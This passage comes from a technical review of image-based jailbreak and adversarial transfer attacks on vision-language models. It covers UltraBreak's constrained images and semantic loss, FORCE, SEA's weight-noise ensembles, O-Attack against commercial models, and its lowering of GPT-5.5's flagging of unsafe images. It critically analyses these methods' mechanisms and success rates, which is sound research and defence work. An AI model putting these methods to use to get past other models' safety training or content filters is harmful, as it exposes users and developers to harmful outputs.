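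Without the constraints, the finished image had no recognisable structure. The random transformations produced patterns resembling text, and the penalty made these smoother and more coherent. Cui and colleagues suggest that such patterns transfer because VLMs from different developers all learn to read text in pictures. There is a loose parallel in language models without vision. Angell (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transfer far more often than ones written in cipher, which depend on the quirks of particular models.

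The suggestion is plausible, but the experiments don't test whether the target models read the patterns as text. Cui and colleagues say that UltraBreak's failures follow no consistent pattern across requests or models, which makes the mechanism hard to interpret.

The total-variation penalty seems to matter less than the constraints as a whole. On Qwen-VL-Chat and GLM-4.1V, average success was 65.9% without the penalty and 69.4% at the strength Cui and colleagues chose. All of that gain came from Qwen-VL-Chat, since GLM-4.1V was slightly easier to jailbreak without the penalty. A stronger penalty lowered success on both models. Varying the view of the image also helps with several surrogates. *Mosaic* (2026), an ensemble jailbreak of closed VLMs, worked better with moderate-sized crops than with very small crops or the full image.

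### A loss based on meaning

Earlier image jailbreaks usually fix a target answer in advance and minimise the cross-entropy loss on its exact words. A model can comply in many other words, but this loss measures only how likely the fixed answer is.

UltraBreak compares vectors instead. A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with related meanings often have similar embeddings. At each position t in the answer, the surrogate assigns a probability to every token. UltraBreak averages all the embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, to get an expected embedding μₜ. It then compares μₜ with a vector eₜ taken from the chosen answer:

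loss = (1/T) Σₜ [1 − cos(μₜ, eₜ)],

where T is the number of tokens in the chosen answer. The loss is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction at every position.

Suppose the surrogate gives the chosen word a probability of 1% and some other word 99%, and that all word embeddings have equal length. The cross-entropy loss is 4.6 whatever the other word is. If the other word is a near-synonym whose embedding has a cosine of 0.8 with that of the chosen word, the cosine loss is only 0.20. If the other word is unrelated, with a cosine of 0, the cosine loss is 0.99. Under the cosine loss, the optimisation therefore gains little from changing the image further once the surrogate's most likely word is close enough in meaning to the chosen one.

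The vector eₜ is a weighted average of the embeddings of the t-th word and all later words in the chosen answer, with more weight on words close to what the surrogate is already likely to output. This is the same kind of calculation as attention in language models, and one parameter controls how evenly the weight is spread.

That parameter has to be set carefully. When all the weight was on the current word, the image made the surrogate produce the first word of the chosen answer with near certainty, much as cross-entropy would. With a moderate spread, some probability moved to other openings that also led to compliance. When the weight was spread too evenly, the most likely first token was a comma, which occurs later in the chosen answer but is useless as an opening.

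Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the loss works token by token and only approximates the meaning of a sentence. A loss on whole sentences would be better, but a language model generates text by sampling, and gradients cannot pass through that step.

### Results on open and commercial models

Cui and colleagues used Qwen2-VL-7B as the surrogate and optimised on a small set of requests from SafeBench, a collection of harmful requests sorted by topic. They then tried one finished image on five other open VLMs: Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-v1.6, Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V. The first two belong to the same family as the surrogate but were trained differently.

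The test used 315 SafeBench requests held out from the optimisation. It excluded three topics, such as financial advice, where it is debatable whether an answer is harmful. It also used requests from AdvBench and MM-SafetyBench, a collection of 1,680 requests designed for VLMs. Neither was used in the optimisation, so they also test whether the image works on requests from other datasets.

The judge was a classifier from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark. It labels each response yes or no, depending on whether the model carried out the request. A response can include a warning and still count as a yes, but it must carry out the request rather than only discuss it.

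Cui and colleagues compared UltraBreak with three other attacks. VAJM is their name for Qi and colleagues' method. UMK optimises an image and a piece of text together. FigStep writes each request into a picture without any optimisation, so it needs a new picture for each one. The table gives average success rates on the target models, excluding the surrogate.

| Requests and target models | No attack | VAJM | UMK | FigStep | UltraBreak |
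| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeBench, five open VLMs | 40.57% | 41.46% | 20.00% | 66.54% | 71.05% |
| AdvBench, five open VLMs | 5.96% | 5.61% | 5.19% | – | 52.19% |
| MM-SafetyBench, five open VLMs | 35.10% | 28.16% | 21.82% | – | 58.50% |
| Mixed subset, three commercial VLMs | 20.00% | 11.48% | 14.59% | – | 32.26% |

UltraBreak had the highest average in every row. Its lead over the two optimised attacks is large, but neither was a strong competitor here. UMK clearly overfitted to the surrogate. It succeeded on 98% of SafeBench requests there, compared with 82% for UltraBreak, but did worse than no attack on the other models. VAJM failed even on the surrogate, where it reduced compliance from 18% to 1%, so its poor results on other models are weak evidence about transfer.

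FigStep, which uses no surrogate, came much closer, at only about 5 points behind UltraBreak on SafeBench, and it did better on Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V. Hand-composed images can therefore jailbreak many open VLMs without a surrogate, so the dispute over one surrogate or several makes sense only for optimised images, which can be universal. FigStep also does less well on some newer models. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that its success rate was 13% on Qwen3-VL-8B and at most 1% on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

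The three commercial models in the table were small. UltraBreak raised success from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. UMK did about as well on GPT-4.1-nano, at 38%. Cui and colleagues left the most harmful requests out of this test, partly to reduce the risk that the companies would block them, and they used milder wording, so the commercial rates are not comparable with those in the rows above.

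### Subtracting the text

The "no attack" column lacks the attack's wording, so it is not a text-only control. Cui and colleagues ran such a control on four of the five open target models, omitting Kimi-VL. Here "plain" means the request alone, "text" means the request in the attack's wording, and "both" means that wording plus the optimised image.

| Target model | SafeBench, plain | SafeBench, text | SafeBench, both | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, text | AdvBench, both |
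| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.86% | 51.11% | 72.70% | 1.92% | 10.38% | 71.92% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.29% | 12.38% | 60.32% | 0.00% | 0.38% | 35.77% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 80.32% | 92.06% | 88.25% | 21.35% | 91.15% | 92.88% |
| GLM-4.1V | 46.03% | 7.62% | 66.03% | 2.12% | 2.12% | 30.00% |
| Average | 40.88% | 40.79% | 71.83% | 6.35% | 25.48% | 57.64% |

UltraBreak's full attack has a success rate of 71.83% on SafeBench and 57.64% on AdvBench. Subtracting the text-only averages leaves 31 and 32 points for the image, which is a substantial effect from one surrogate but far below the full rates. The paper reports a text-only average of 25.48% on AdvBench, but the four rates actually average 26.01%. The image's share rounds to 32 points with either figure.

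The image's effect varied widely around the average. With LLaVA on AdvBench, the wording alone succeeded on 91.15% of requests and the wording plus image on 92.88%. If the test used all 520 AdvBench requests, as the percentages imply, the image added nine successes. Plain requests succeeded 21.35% of the time, so nearly all of the attack's gain of more than 70 points came from the text. On SafeBench, adding the image made LLaVA slightly less likely to comply.

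On AdvBench, the wording alone succeeded on 10.38% of requests to Qwen-VL-Chat. Adding the image raised this to 71.92%, or 320 more successes, a gain the wording cannot explain.

Because LLaVA complies with almost everything, the image can add almost nothing to its success rate. Including LLaVA therefore raises the average success rate but lowers the image's average contribution, which is about 42 points on both benchmarks without LLaVA.

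The result for Qwen-VL-Chat might be due to its relatedness to the surrogate. The image also raised the AdvBench rate of GLM-4.1V, which comes from a different developer, from 2% to 30%. Kimi-VL, also unrelated, went from 4% with plain requests to 30% with the image. Kimi-VL had no text-only control, so some of that gain may come from the wording.

On SafeBench, the attack's wording reduced GLM-4.1V's compliance from 46% for the plain requests to 8%, perhaps because it made the requests look more suspicious. Adding the image then raised compliance to 66%. Compared with the attack's wording alone, the image added 58 points, but an attacker without the image could have sent the plain request, so the practical gain was 20 points. If each target model's baseline is whichever kind of text worked better, the average baseline on SafeBench rises to 50.9% and the image's average contribution falls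 to 21 points. On AdvBench, the contribution stays at about 32 points because the plain requests never did better than the attack's wording, so AdvBench gives clearer evidence of the image's effect.

The experiments had no control that paired the same wording with an ordinary picture. This could matter, because a VLM may respond differently to a request when any picture comes with it. In one ablation, an image optimised without the constraints raised GLM-4.1V's compliance on SafeBench from 8% to 48%, even though it was supposed to be badly overfitted. Either that image transferred rather well, or having any picture at all offset the effect of the wording. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by comparing each finished image with the unoptimised image it started from.

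### Removing the components

The ablation also shows what happens when UltraBreak lacks one of its components. The averages cover the same four target models.

| Version | SafeBench, targets | AdvBench, targets | SafeBench, surrogate | AdvBench, surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full UltraBreak | 71.83% | 57.64% | 81.59% | 72.69% |
| No constraints on the image | 51.99% | 29.86% | 89.84% | 63.27% |
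| Cross-entropy instead of the semantic loss | 55.80% | 40.15% | 72.38% | 57.69% |
| Semantic loss without attention weighting | 57.54% | 41.83% | 68.25% | 47.50% |
| Text only | 40.79% | 25.48% | 15.87% | 10.19% |

The constraints mattered most. Without them, AdvBench success on the target models was only about 4 points higher than with text alone, although the image still worked well on the surrogate. Removing the constraints improved the surrogate result on SafeBench, as the overfitting explanation predicts, but reduced it on AdvBench. The constraints therefore seem to help the image generalise to unfamiliar requests as well as to unfamiliar models.

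With the constraints, even the ordinary cross-entropy loss produced some transfer. It beat the text-only control by about 15 points on SafeBench and 14 on AdvBench, a little under half the full method's margin.

On SafeBench, replacing cross-entropy with the semantic loss raised the average from 55.80% to only 57.54% without the attention weighting, but to 71.83% with it. These figures suggest that giving credit for similar words is not enough by itself, and that much of the improvement comes from choosing which words to aim for at each position. The AdvBench average for the version without weighting is unreliable. Two of the four rates behind it, 42.54% and 79.37%, look like copying errors, because they are identical to the SafeBench rates for the same models and no whole number of successes out of 520 requests would produce either one.

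Each version was tested with one image. Qi and colleagues found that four images from the same surrogate could perform very differently on the same target model, so differences of a few points between versions mean little. The effect of removing the constraints is more reliable because it is larger, at 20 points on SafeBench and 28 on AdvBench. No version lacked both the constraints and the semantic loss, so it is unclear how well the plain attack would have done with the same requests and wording.

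### Would a smoother loss surface help?

Cui and colleagues attribute these results to the shape of the loss surface. This surface gives each possible image a height equal to its loss, and optimisation moves downhill on it. If the surface is smooth, neighbouring images have similar losses, but if it is spiky, a tiny change to the image can raise or lower the loss sharply.

A smoother surface could help in two ways. First, it could make the optimisation easier. The constraints make it harder because the image has to work at many positions, sizes and angles. With cross-entropy, the optimisation then tends to get stuck in poor local minima. The ablation supports this. With cross-entropy and the constraints, the image did worse than full UltraBreak even on the surrogate, by 9 points on SafeBench and 15 on AdvBench. Those are failures to optimise, and differences between models need not be involved.

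The other is that a low point on a smooth surface may still be low on another model. Near a minimum, the loss rises by roughly

½ × h × d²,

where h is the curvature of the surface and d is the distance from the minimum. Suppose the target model's surface has the same shape as the surrogate's, but its minimum lies 0.1 away. With a curvature of 100, the loss on the target is 0.5 higher than at its own minimum. With a curvature of 1, it is only 0.005 higher. The numbers are hypothetical, and the surfaces of two real models may differ by much more than a small shift.

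Cui and colleagues plotted each loss over a grid of images varied along two random directions. The cross-entropy surface had sharp fluctuations and scattered minima, while the semantic loss surface was much smoother, with clear low regions. But when all the attention weight was on the current word, the semantic loss was nearly as spiky as cross-entropy, even though it still compared embeddings. The smoothness therefore seems to come from giving weight to later words, which fits the ablation.

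These plots describe only the surrogate, and do not show that the target models have low regions in the same places, or that smoother surfaces predict better transfer from one image to the next. The smoothest version was also not the best. It spread the weight very evenly, which made the surface smoother overall but the minima sharper, and the optimisation drifted towards irrelevant answers.

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, reached a similar diagnosis with a different surrogate, LLaVA-1.5. Their ordinary image jailbreaks sat in such sharp minima that very slight changes to the surrogate's weights could stop them from working. They also mixed the internal vectors produced by a jailbreak image with those produced by a natural one. In a late layer, the jailbreak still worked when 40% of the mix came from the natural image, but in an earlier layer that share had to stay below 10%.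 As the optimisation went on, the attack also relied increasingly on fine detail in the image, which is roughly what a total-variation penalty suppresses.

FORCE, their remedy, also uses one surrogate. It searches for images whose neighbours also work, and it reduces the influence of fine detail. The gains were modest. With up to 100 images per request, FORCE raised the success rate from 53% to 64% on Idefics3 and from 61% to 69% on LLaVA-v1.6. With a single image, the rate rose from 36% to 42% on Idefics3 and stayed at 26% on LLaVA-v1.6.

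FORCE seeks a flatter minimum but still optimizes the image toward a fixed opening for the answer, whereas UltraBreak also relaxes the target answer. This suggests another reason the semantic loss helps. Models word their agreement differently, so an image optimized for one phrasing may fail on a model that would have complied in other words. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues similarly identify a required response pattern as a superfluous constraint in text jailbreaks, and they improve transfer by removing such constraints. FORCE's smaller gains are consistent with relaxing the answer mattering more than flatness, but this is only suggestive because the two attacks used different surrogates, wording and numbers of attempts. A direct test would add FORCE's flattening to UltraBreak's constraints while keeping the exact answer.

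Jailbreak images may also be less isolated than plots along straight lines suggest. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, took two images that jailbroke Qwen3-VL-8B and tested 21 evenly spaced blends along the straight line between them. Only 12 worked. When they optimised a curved path between the same two images, all 21 points on it worked. Low-loss images can therefore form a connected region even when the straight line between them crosses a high-loss barrier. This was again measured on the surrogate, so it doesn't show which parts of the region, if any, would also work on another model.

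### The choice and size of the surrogate

UltraBreak also transferred from surrogates other than Qwen2-VL. Cui and colleagues repeated the attack on SafeBench with other surrogates, one at a time, and success on the remaining models rose in each case. It rose less with LLaVA-v1.6, which they attribute to that model's weak safety training. This explanation fits the text-only results. If the wording alone makes the surrogate comply, the loss starts low and optimizing the image can reduce it only a little. A good surrogate for this attack may therefore need to refuse before the image is optimized.

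This suggests that even if a single surrogate can be enough, the choice of surrogate matters. An attacker with only LLaVA would have had a weaker attack, and might have concluded that more surrogates were necessary when a different one would have been enough.

Transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and declined with a larger target in tests using Qwen2-VL surrogates of 2 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL targets of 3, 7 and 32 billion. These tests covered only two surrogate sizes and one model family.

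On much stronger commercial models, UltraBreak gave no clear gain:

| Target model | No attack | VAJM | UMK | UltraBreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 24% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 16% | 20% |

All the percentages are multiples of two, which would fit a test of 50 requests. If so, the rise on GPT-5 is one request. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three attacks did worse than the plain requests, possibly because the unusual image or wording made the model more cautious. None of the commercial models had a text-only control, so even the 12-point average gain on the smaller ones could come partly from the text.

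Cui and colleagues blame the gap in size, since they assume these models are at least ten times as large as the surrogate. The trend within the Qwen family supports this, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also differ from the open models in their safety training, design and any filters the companies run alongside them. Size also cannot explain all the variation among the open models. Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GLM-4.1V are all fairly close to the surrogate in size, yet the image's contribution on AdvBench was 62, 35 and 28 points, respectively. In recognition attacks, small encoders often mislead commercial models that are presumably far larger, so a size gap is not a general barrier to transfer, though it may be one for jailbreaks.

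To test whether surrogate size is the obstacle, researchers would need to try larger surrogates from one family against the same commercial models, with the same requests and a text-only control. If size is the obstacle, success should rise steadily as the surrogates grow. Researchers would need several images per surrogate to separate a trend from luck. A second experiment could hold size fixed and compare open target models that differ only in safety training. If success fell sharply with more safety training, a larger surrogate might not help the attacker much. Cui and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to use surrogates of frontier size, but open models between 7 billion parameters and that scale would already be informative.

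Lin and colleagues also had little success on commercial models. Using a 7-billion-parameter surrogate and up to 100 images per request, FORCE succeeded on at most 3% of requests on GPT-5, 5% on Claude Sonnet 4, and 19% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This spread suggests that factors besides size also matter, although the companies do not publish the sizes of these models.

Zhang and colleagues report much higher success rates in October 2026. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the base model, their images succeeded on 42% of requests on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17% and 20% for FigStep. Both targets are much newer than the base model. However, the result does not show that one surrogate is enough by itself, because the transfer method also trains two small classifiers for each target model. These learn from the target's earlier responses to predict whether it will answer and whether the answer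 will be harmful, so the attack is not a pure transfer attack.

### No comparison with an ensemble

The reported UltraBreak experiments never use more than one surrogate at a time, and none of the baselines is an ensemble attack. VAJM and UMK used the same single surrogate as UltraBreak, and FigStep used none.

Several surrogates do not seem necessary for attacking open VLMs. One image trained on one surrogate raised attack success by tens of points over the text alone on three of four target models. The attack did not work on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it is unknown whether an attack trained on several surrogates would have.

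These results are compatible with the claim that more surrogates help. AdvBench success on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V was between 30% and 36%, so an ensemble could still do much better. Testing this would be straightforward because the cosine loss has the same scale for every model and can be summed over surrogates with different vocabularies. An ensemble might also make the attacker less dependent on choosing the right surrogate, as it did with image encoders.

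Using a single surrogate takes less compute. An iteration of UltraBreak took 7.55 seconds, 17% longer than the 6.44 seconds for cross-entropy without constraints, and a second surrogate of similar size would roughly double the time. Zhang and colleagues considered adding up the losses of several VLMs but used their small classifiers instead to save compute, so they do not report how well an ensemble would have done either.

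UltraBreak's figures come from its own developers. *UltraBreak Universal VLM Jailbreak* (2026), an entry in the software company Promptfoo's database of attacks on language models, labels the evidence as reported by the paper. Later work does not always use UltraBreak as a baseline. The baselines in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, for example, include FORCE and FigStep but not UltraBreak.

That study does provide some separate evidence about single-surrogate attacks, because Zhang and colleagues ran FORCE themselves. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the only surrogate, its images succeeded on 66% of requests on InternVL3.5-8B and 75% on Gemma-3-12B, where plain text succeeded on about 5%. In Lin and colleagues' original tests, which used LLaVA-1.5 as the surrogate, FORCE succeeded on 3% to 28% of requests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, depending on the set of requests. The models and judges differ too much for a direct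 comparison, but if the newer figures hold up, a second attack has transferred well from one surrogate without UltraBreak's constraints or semantic loss.

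## Results by number of surrogates, and ways to make one model act as several

The cleanest way to measure what extra surrogates add is to change only their number and keep the attack the same. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Attack to Fool Them All* for a recognition attack on recent commercial models, though Cui and colleagues did not do it for UltraBreak. The 2026 attack, O-Attack, succeeded 60% of the time with one encoder and more often with two and three. Even with one encoder, it succeeded more often than some older methods did with three.

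### How O-Attack works

Like M-Attack, O-Attack alters a photograph to move its vectors in CLIP encoders towards those of a goal image. Most earlier attacks use only the vector from an encoder's last layer, but O-Attack compares the two images at several late layers and averages the results. Nie and colleagues had found that CLIP resembled an open VLM, InternVL-3.5, more closely at some of these layers than at the last one. The attack also uses CLIP's text encoder to pull the photograph towards captions of the goal image and away from captions of the original.

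At each step, O-Attack also randomly sets some of the encoder's internal values to zero, as Ghost Networks did with image classifiers. This dropout means the image has to work on many slightly different versions of each encoder. The limit on the dropout rises during the optimisation.

Finally, the attack penalises disagreement. It scores the image on every combination of surrogate and random crop, and maximises

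average score − λ × variance of the scores,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one image scores 0.9 on one surrogate and 0.3 on another, while a second image scores 0.6 on both. The averages are equal, but the variances are 0.09 and 0, so the attack prefers the second image. The variance has two parts: how much the scores vary within each surrogate, and how far apart the surrogates' averages are. With a single surrogate the second part is zero, and the penalty only makes the image more consistent across crops and dropout patterns.

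### One to four encoders

The table shows average success on six commercial models: Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6. Each attack could change a colour value by at most 16 steps, and the judge used the stricter similarity threshold of 0.5. FOA-Attack comes from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), and M-Attack-V2 comes from Zhao and colleagues. MPCAttack combines CLIP with other kinds of encoder.

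| Attack | Surrogates | Average success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of Attack | 1 | 0.7% |
| O-Attack | 1 | 60.0% |
| O-Attack | 2 | 70.3% or 74.9%, depending on the pair |
| AnyAttack | 3 | 2.1% |
| M-Attack | 3 | 39.7% |
| FOA-Attack | 3 | 46.2% |
| O-Attack | 3 | 81.4% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 | 69.2% |
| O-Attack | 4 | 82.2% |
| MPCAttack | at least 5 | 69.7% |

O-Attack with one encoder beat FOA-Attack with three by about 14 percentage points. It did not match M-Attack-V2, which used four, but O-Attack with either pair of encoders did. The method matters more than the number of surrogates here, since Chain of Attack and O-Attack each used one CLIP model and their success rates were 0.7% and 60.0%. Single-encoder O-Attack's success rate ranged from 48.6% to 71.3% across the six target models. For recognition attacks on these models, several surrogates are not necessary unless "success" means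 a rate well above 60%.

Nie and colleagues report a result for only one encoder on its own, so 60.0% may be typical of single encoders or unusually high. The choice of encoder could matter a great deal, since the success rates of different encoder pairs on Claude 3.7 ranged from 5% to 70% in the tests of M-Attack-V2.

Adding surrogates still helped. Going from one encoder to two gained 10 to 15 points, and going from two to three gained about 7 to 11. The fourth added only 0.8 points on average, with success rising from 77.2% to 82.0% on GPT-5.4 but falling from 80.9% to 78.0% on Gemini 3.1. The four-encoder results are whole percentages on every model, which suggests a test on about 100 images instead of 1,000, so the 0.8-point average gain is probably noise.

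This plateau may have more to do with the choice of the fourth encoder than with the number of encoders. The fourth had the same CLIP ViT-B/32 architecture as one of the first three, though it was trained on different data. A less similar encoder might have helped more.

The ablations help show how much the extra encoders contributed. With three encoders but neither the late layers nor the dropout, the success rate was 59.8%, almost the same as for the full method with one encoder. Removing only the dropout lowered the success rate from 81.4% to 71.2%, about the same drop as removing one encoder. Most of these ablations seem to use about 100 images, so the comparison is approximate.

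Using different encoders seems to help more than using more crops with one encoder, though. The attack computes a gradient for each combination of encoder and crop. One encoder with ten crops needs ten gradients per step and reached 60.0%, while three encoders with three crops each need nine and reached 71.7%. The encoders differ in size, so this is not an exact comparison of computing time, but it suggests that the ensemble's advantage did not come just from computing more gradients.

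Nie and colleagues also prove a bound that helps explain why random variation might not replace other models. Suppose that the target's score is an average over the same combinations of surrogate, crop and dropout as in the optimisation, only with different weights. If the sampled scores have average μ and standard deviation σ, the target's score is at least

μ − √κ × σ,

where κ measures how much the weights differ. For μ = 0.6 and κ = 1, the guaranteed score is 0.5 if σ is 0.1, but only 0.3 if σ is 0.3. More consistent scores therefore give a better guarantee. But the guarantee covers only targets that behave like some mixture of the sampled variations, and nothing ensures that a commercial model does. With one surrogate, all the variations come from a single encoder, so a target that relies on quite different features may lie outside anything they can represent.

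Recognition attacks can have serious practical consequences even when the model never produces harmful text. With three encoders, O-Attack lowered the share of unsafe images that GPT-5.5 flagged from 76.3% to 9.1%, averaged over four categories. Nie and colleagues do not report this test with one encoder.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that have to respect price limits, also reports success rates by number of surrogates. On GPT-4o, images optimised against one VLM succeeded 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the VLM. Using both raised the rate to 41%, and adding a third and a fourth raised it to 43% and 45%. The paper describes these values as descriptive and rounded, so the last two gains mean little. As with O-Attack, the second surrogate helped most and the benefit soon levelled off. But single surrogates did much worse than they did with O-Attack,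 so how well one surrogate works depends heavily on the attack.

### Two surrogates for an image jailbreak

Lin and colleagues, who developed FORCE, ran a smaller comparison for image jailbreaks. They optimised ordinary jailbreak images against LLaVA-1.5 alone and against LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP together. The table shows success on 100 harmful requests, for each of which the attacker could try up to 100 images.

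| Target model | One surrogate | Two surrogates | One surrogate, random resizing | One surrogate, FORCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 61% | 59% | 65% | 69% |
| Idefics3 | 53% | 60% | 62% | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5% | 4% | 9% | 11% |

Adding a second surrogate helped on Idefics3 but made almost no difference on the other targets. Random resizing with one surrogate did at least as well as using two on every target. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' results for larger ensembles. However, this test used only two surrogates, both with Vicuna as their language model, and a more varied pair might have done better.

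FORCE is meant to remove the image's reliance on features peculiar to the surrogate, such as fine detail. When Lin and colleagues restricted the optimisation to fine detail, the loss on the surrogate fell to 0.08 after 900 steps, compared with 0.36 when they restricted it to coarse structure. Fine detail therefore fools the surrogate easily but apparently works poorly on other models. FORCE divides the changes to the image into bands, from coarse to fine, and weakens any band that matters more than the next coarser one.

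FORCE's other correction favours images whose neighbours also jailbreak the surrogate even though its early layers represent them differently. On Idefics3, the correction for fine detail alone raised success from 53% to 59%, the correction for early layers alone raised it to 55%, and both together raised it to 64%. A step of FORCE took about 26% longer than an ordinary step.

The targets on which FORCE did well are fairly similar to its surrogate. LLaVA-v1.6 is a later model in the same series, and InstructBLIP, where success was 92%, has the same language model as the surrogate. Idefics3 is less closely related, but it also feeds the output of a separate vision encoder into a language model. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures on Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL to "early fusion", which means processing images and text in one shared space from the start. That can't be the whole explanation,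 because Qwen2.5-VL also has a separate encoder and a connector. UltraBreak had much more success on Qwen2.5-VL with a surrogate from the same family, which may be because the surrogate was more closely related, the method was better, or both.

The absolute success rates are hard to interpret because each method had many attempts. If a model complied by chance in 1% of independent trials, at least one of 100 trials would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Lin and colleagues give no control with 100 unoptimised images, so it is unclear how much of the 64% on Idefics3 is due to the optimisation. The comparison between methods is still fair, because each had the same number of attempts.

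### Imitating fine-tuned versions of a model

Schaeffer and colleagues got strong transfer from eight surrogates, all closely related to the target. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (SEA), Wang and colleagues imitate a group of related surrogates with one open model. Their attacker has the original Qwen2-VL and knows that a company has fine-tuned it, but can't access the fine-tuned model's weights or responses.

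At each step, SEA adds fresh random noise to the weights of the original's vision encoder and optimises the image against the result. Real fine-tuning does not change weights at random, but the noise should still make the image less sensitive to such changes. If every weight moves independently with variance σ², the loss rises on average by about

½ × σ² × (sum of the curvatures in all weight directions).

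Minimising the average loss under noise favours images that keep working when the weights change slightly. SEA also adds a text instruction on how the model should begin its answer, so a text-only control is essential.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on data meant to improve its safety, retraining different parts of the model each time. They then tested 520 requests.

| Parts retrained | Text only | Ordinary jailbreak image | SEA |
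| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 2.3% | 43.1% | 93.1% |
| Language model and connector | 1.5% | 46.3% | 92.6% |
| Language model and vision encoder | 1.9% | 0% | 89.2% |
| All three | 1.9% | 0% | 86.5% |

The ordinary image partly worked when the encoder stayed the same and failed completely when it changed. SEA worked in all four cases, and the results were similar for the 2-billion-parameter version.

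Neither the text nor the image alone explains this result. On the fully retrained model, the attack succeeded 86.5% of the time when it combined the added text with an image optimised with noise. Without the added text, that rate fell to 17.7%. With the text and an image optimised without noise, it was 1.9%, the same as with the text alone.

That figure doesn't show how often the answers were harmful, because the judge only checked that an answer contained the chosen opening and no stock refusal phrase. A separate test used the image without the added text and gave the fully retrained model prompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations. The share of toxic continuations was 5% with no attack, 1% with the ordinary image and 49% with SEA. The noise therefore made the image itself transfer, at least for toxicity.

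Wang and colleagues say that their images transferred poorly to GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the original model's family. Small random changes to one model's weights produce only models with similar weights, and a newly trained model is unlikely to be among them. The study also does not compare the noise with an ensemble of real fine-tuned versions, so it is unclear how well the noise replaces them.

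### A jailbreak from one encoder

The surrogate for an image jailbreak can be a single encoder instead of a whole VLM. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used one CLIP encoder. Its attack, TA-SPA, starts with a picture related to the harmful request and moves the picture's CLIP vectors towards those of several paraphrases of the request. It trains small networks to separate the meaning in CLIP's vectors from other features, and concentrates on the meaning. TA-SPA makes a separate image for each request, so the attack is not universal.

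TA-SPA, which uses one surrogate, succeeded on 52.3% of requests on GPT-4o, 68.9% on Gemini and 35.7% on the Chinese model ERNIE. These rates are limited evidence that one surrogate is enough, because the starting pictures may account for most of the success. In a control on MiniGPT-4, the starting picture alone succeeded 45.0% of the time, and adding random noise raised this to 46.0%. The full attack reached 60.0%, so the optimisation added 15 percentage points over the starting picture. Li and colleagues report no such control for the commercial models.

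The size of the gain also depended on the encoder. Success on MiniGPT-4 was 55.0% with BLIP instead of CLIP, and 50.0% with SigLIP, only five points above the unoptimised picture. The main comparisons used 40 requests, so differences of this size are uncertain. Directly matching CLIP's vectors, without the other techniques, gave 18.2%, much lower than the unoptimised picture. A single encoder can evidently help guide a jailbreak, but careless optimisation against it can reduce the success rate.

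### Learning from the target's responses

*Jailbreak Connectivity* is harder to categorise. Zhang and colleagues compute the jailbreak loss on one VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, but they also train two small classifiers, one for refusals and one for harmfulness, on each target's responses to a set of jailbreak images. They then optimise images for a low loss on Qwen3-VL and favourable predictions from both classifiers.

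These classifiers approximate the target's behaviour. The attacker does not need the target's weights, but the information in the classifiers comes from the target, much as in the ensemble search of Cai and colleagues.

| Attack from Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FORCE | 66.1% | 74.6% |
| Full method, both classifiers | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| Without the harmfulness classifier | 54.9% | 54.0% |
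| Without the refusal classifier | 39.3% | 55.6% |

Removing either of this method's classifiers lowered success on the targets by 15 to 31 points, but did not reduce it on Qwen3-VL itself. Feedback from the target therefore helped this method a lot, yet FORCE, which does not train on the target's responses, came within four points of the full method on both targets.

It is unknown whether the same is true of commercial models, because Zhang and colleagues neither tested FORCE nor removed the classifiers in their experiments on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their success rates on these models could depend mostly on the feedback. In a separate test of universality, one image jailbroke Qwen3-VL on 34 of 40 new requests and InternVL3.5 on 22.

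### What should count as one surrogate?

"One surrogate" could mean a single set of downloaded weights that the attacker leaves unchanged. This definition is easy to check, but it would exclude O-Attack's dropout and SEA's noise while allowing random changes to the image, which serve much the same purpose. It would also be a poor measure of how hard the attack is to carry out, since anyone with the weights can add noise to them.

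A second meaning allows random variation of one set of weights. This better fits the dispute over whether an attacker has to find several suitable models. SEA may optimise against hundreds of noisy encoders, but the attacker downloads one model and uses no information from any other.

The third possible meaning is a single source of information about the target. This definition distinguishes *Jailbreak Connectivity*, which learns from the target's responses as well as from Qwen3-VL. But it works poorly for counting surrogates, because three CLIP encoders trained on similar data may provide only slightly more information than one, and there is no agreed way to measure how much more.

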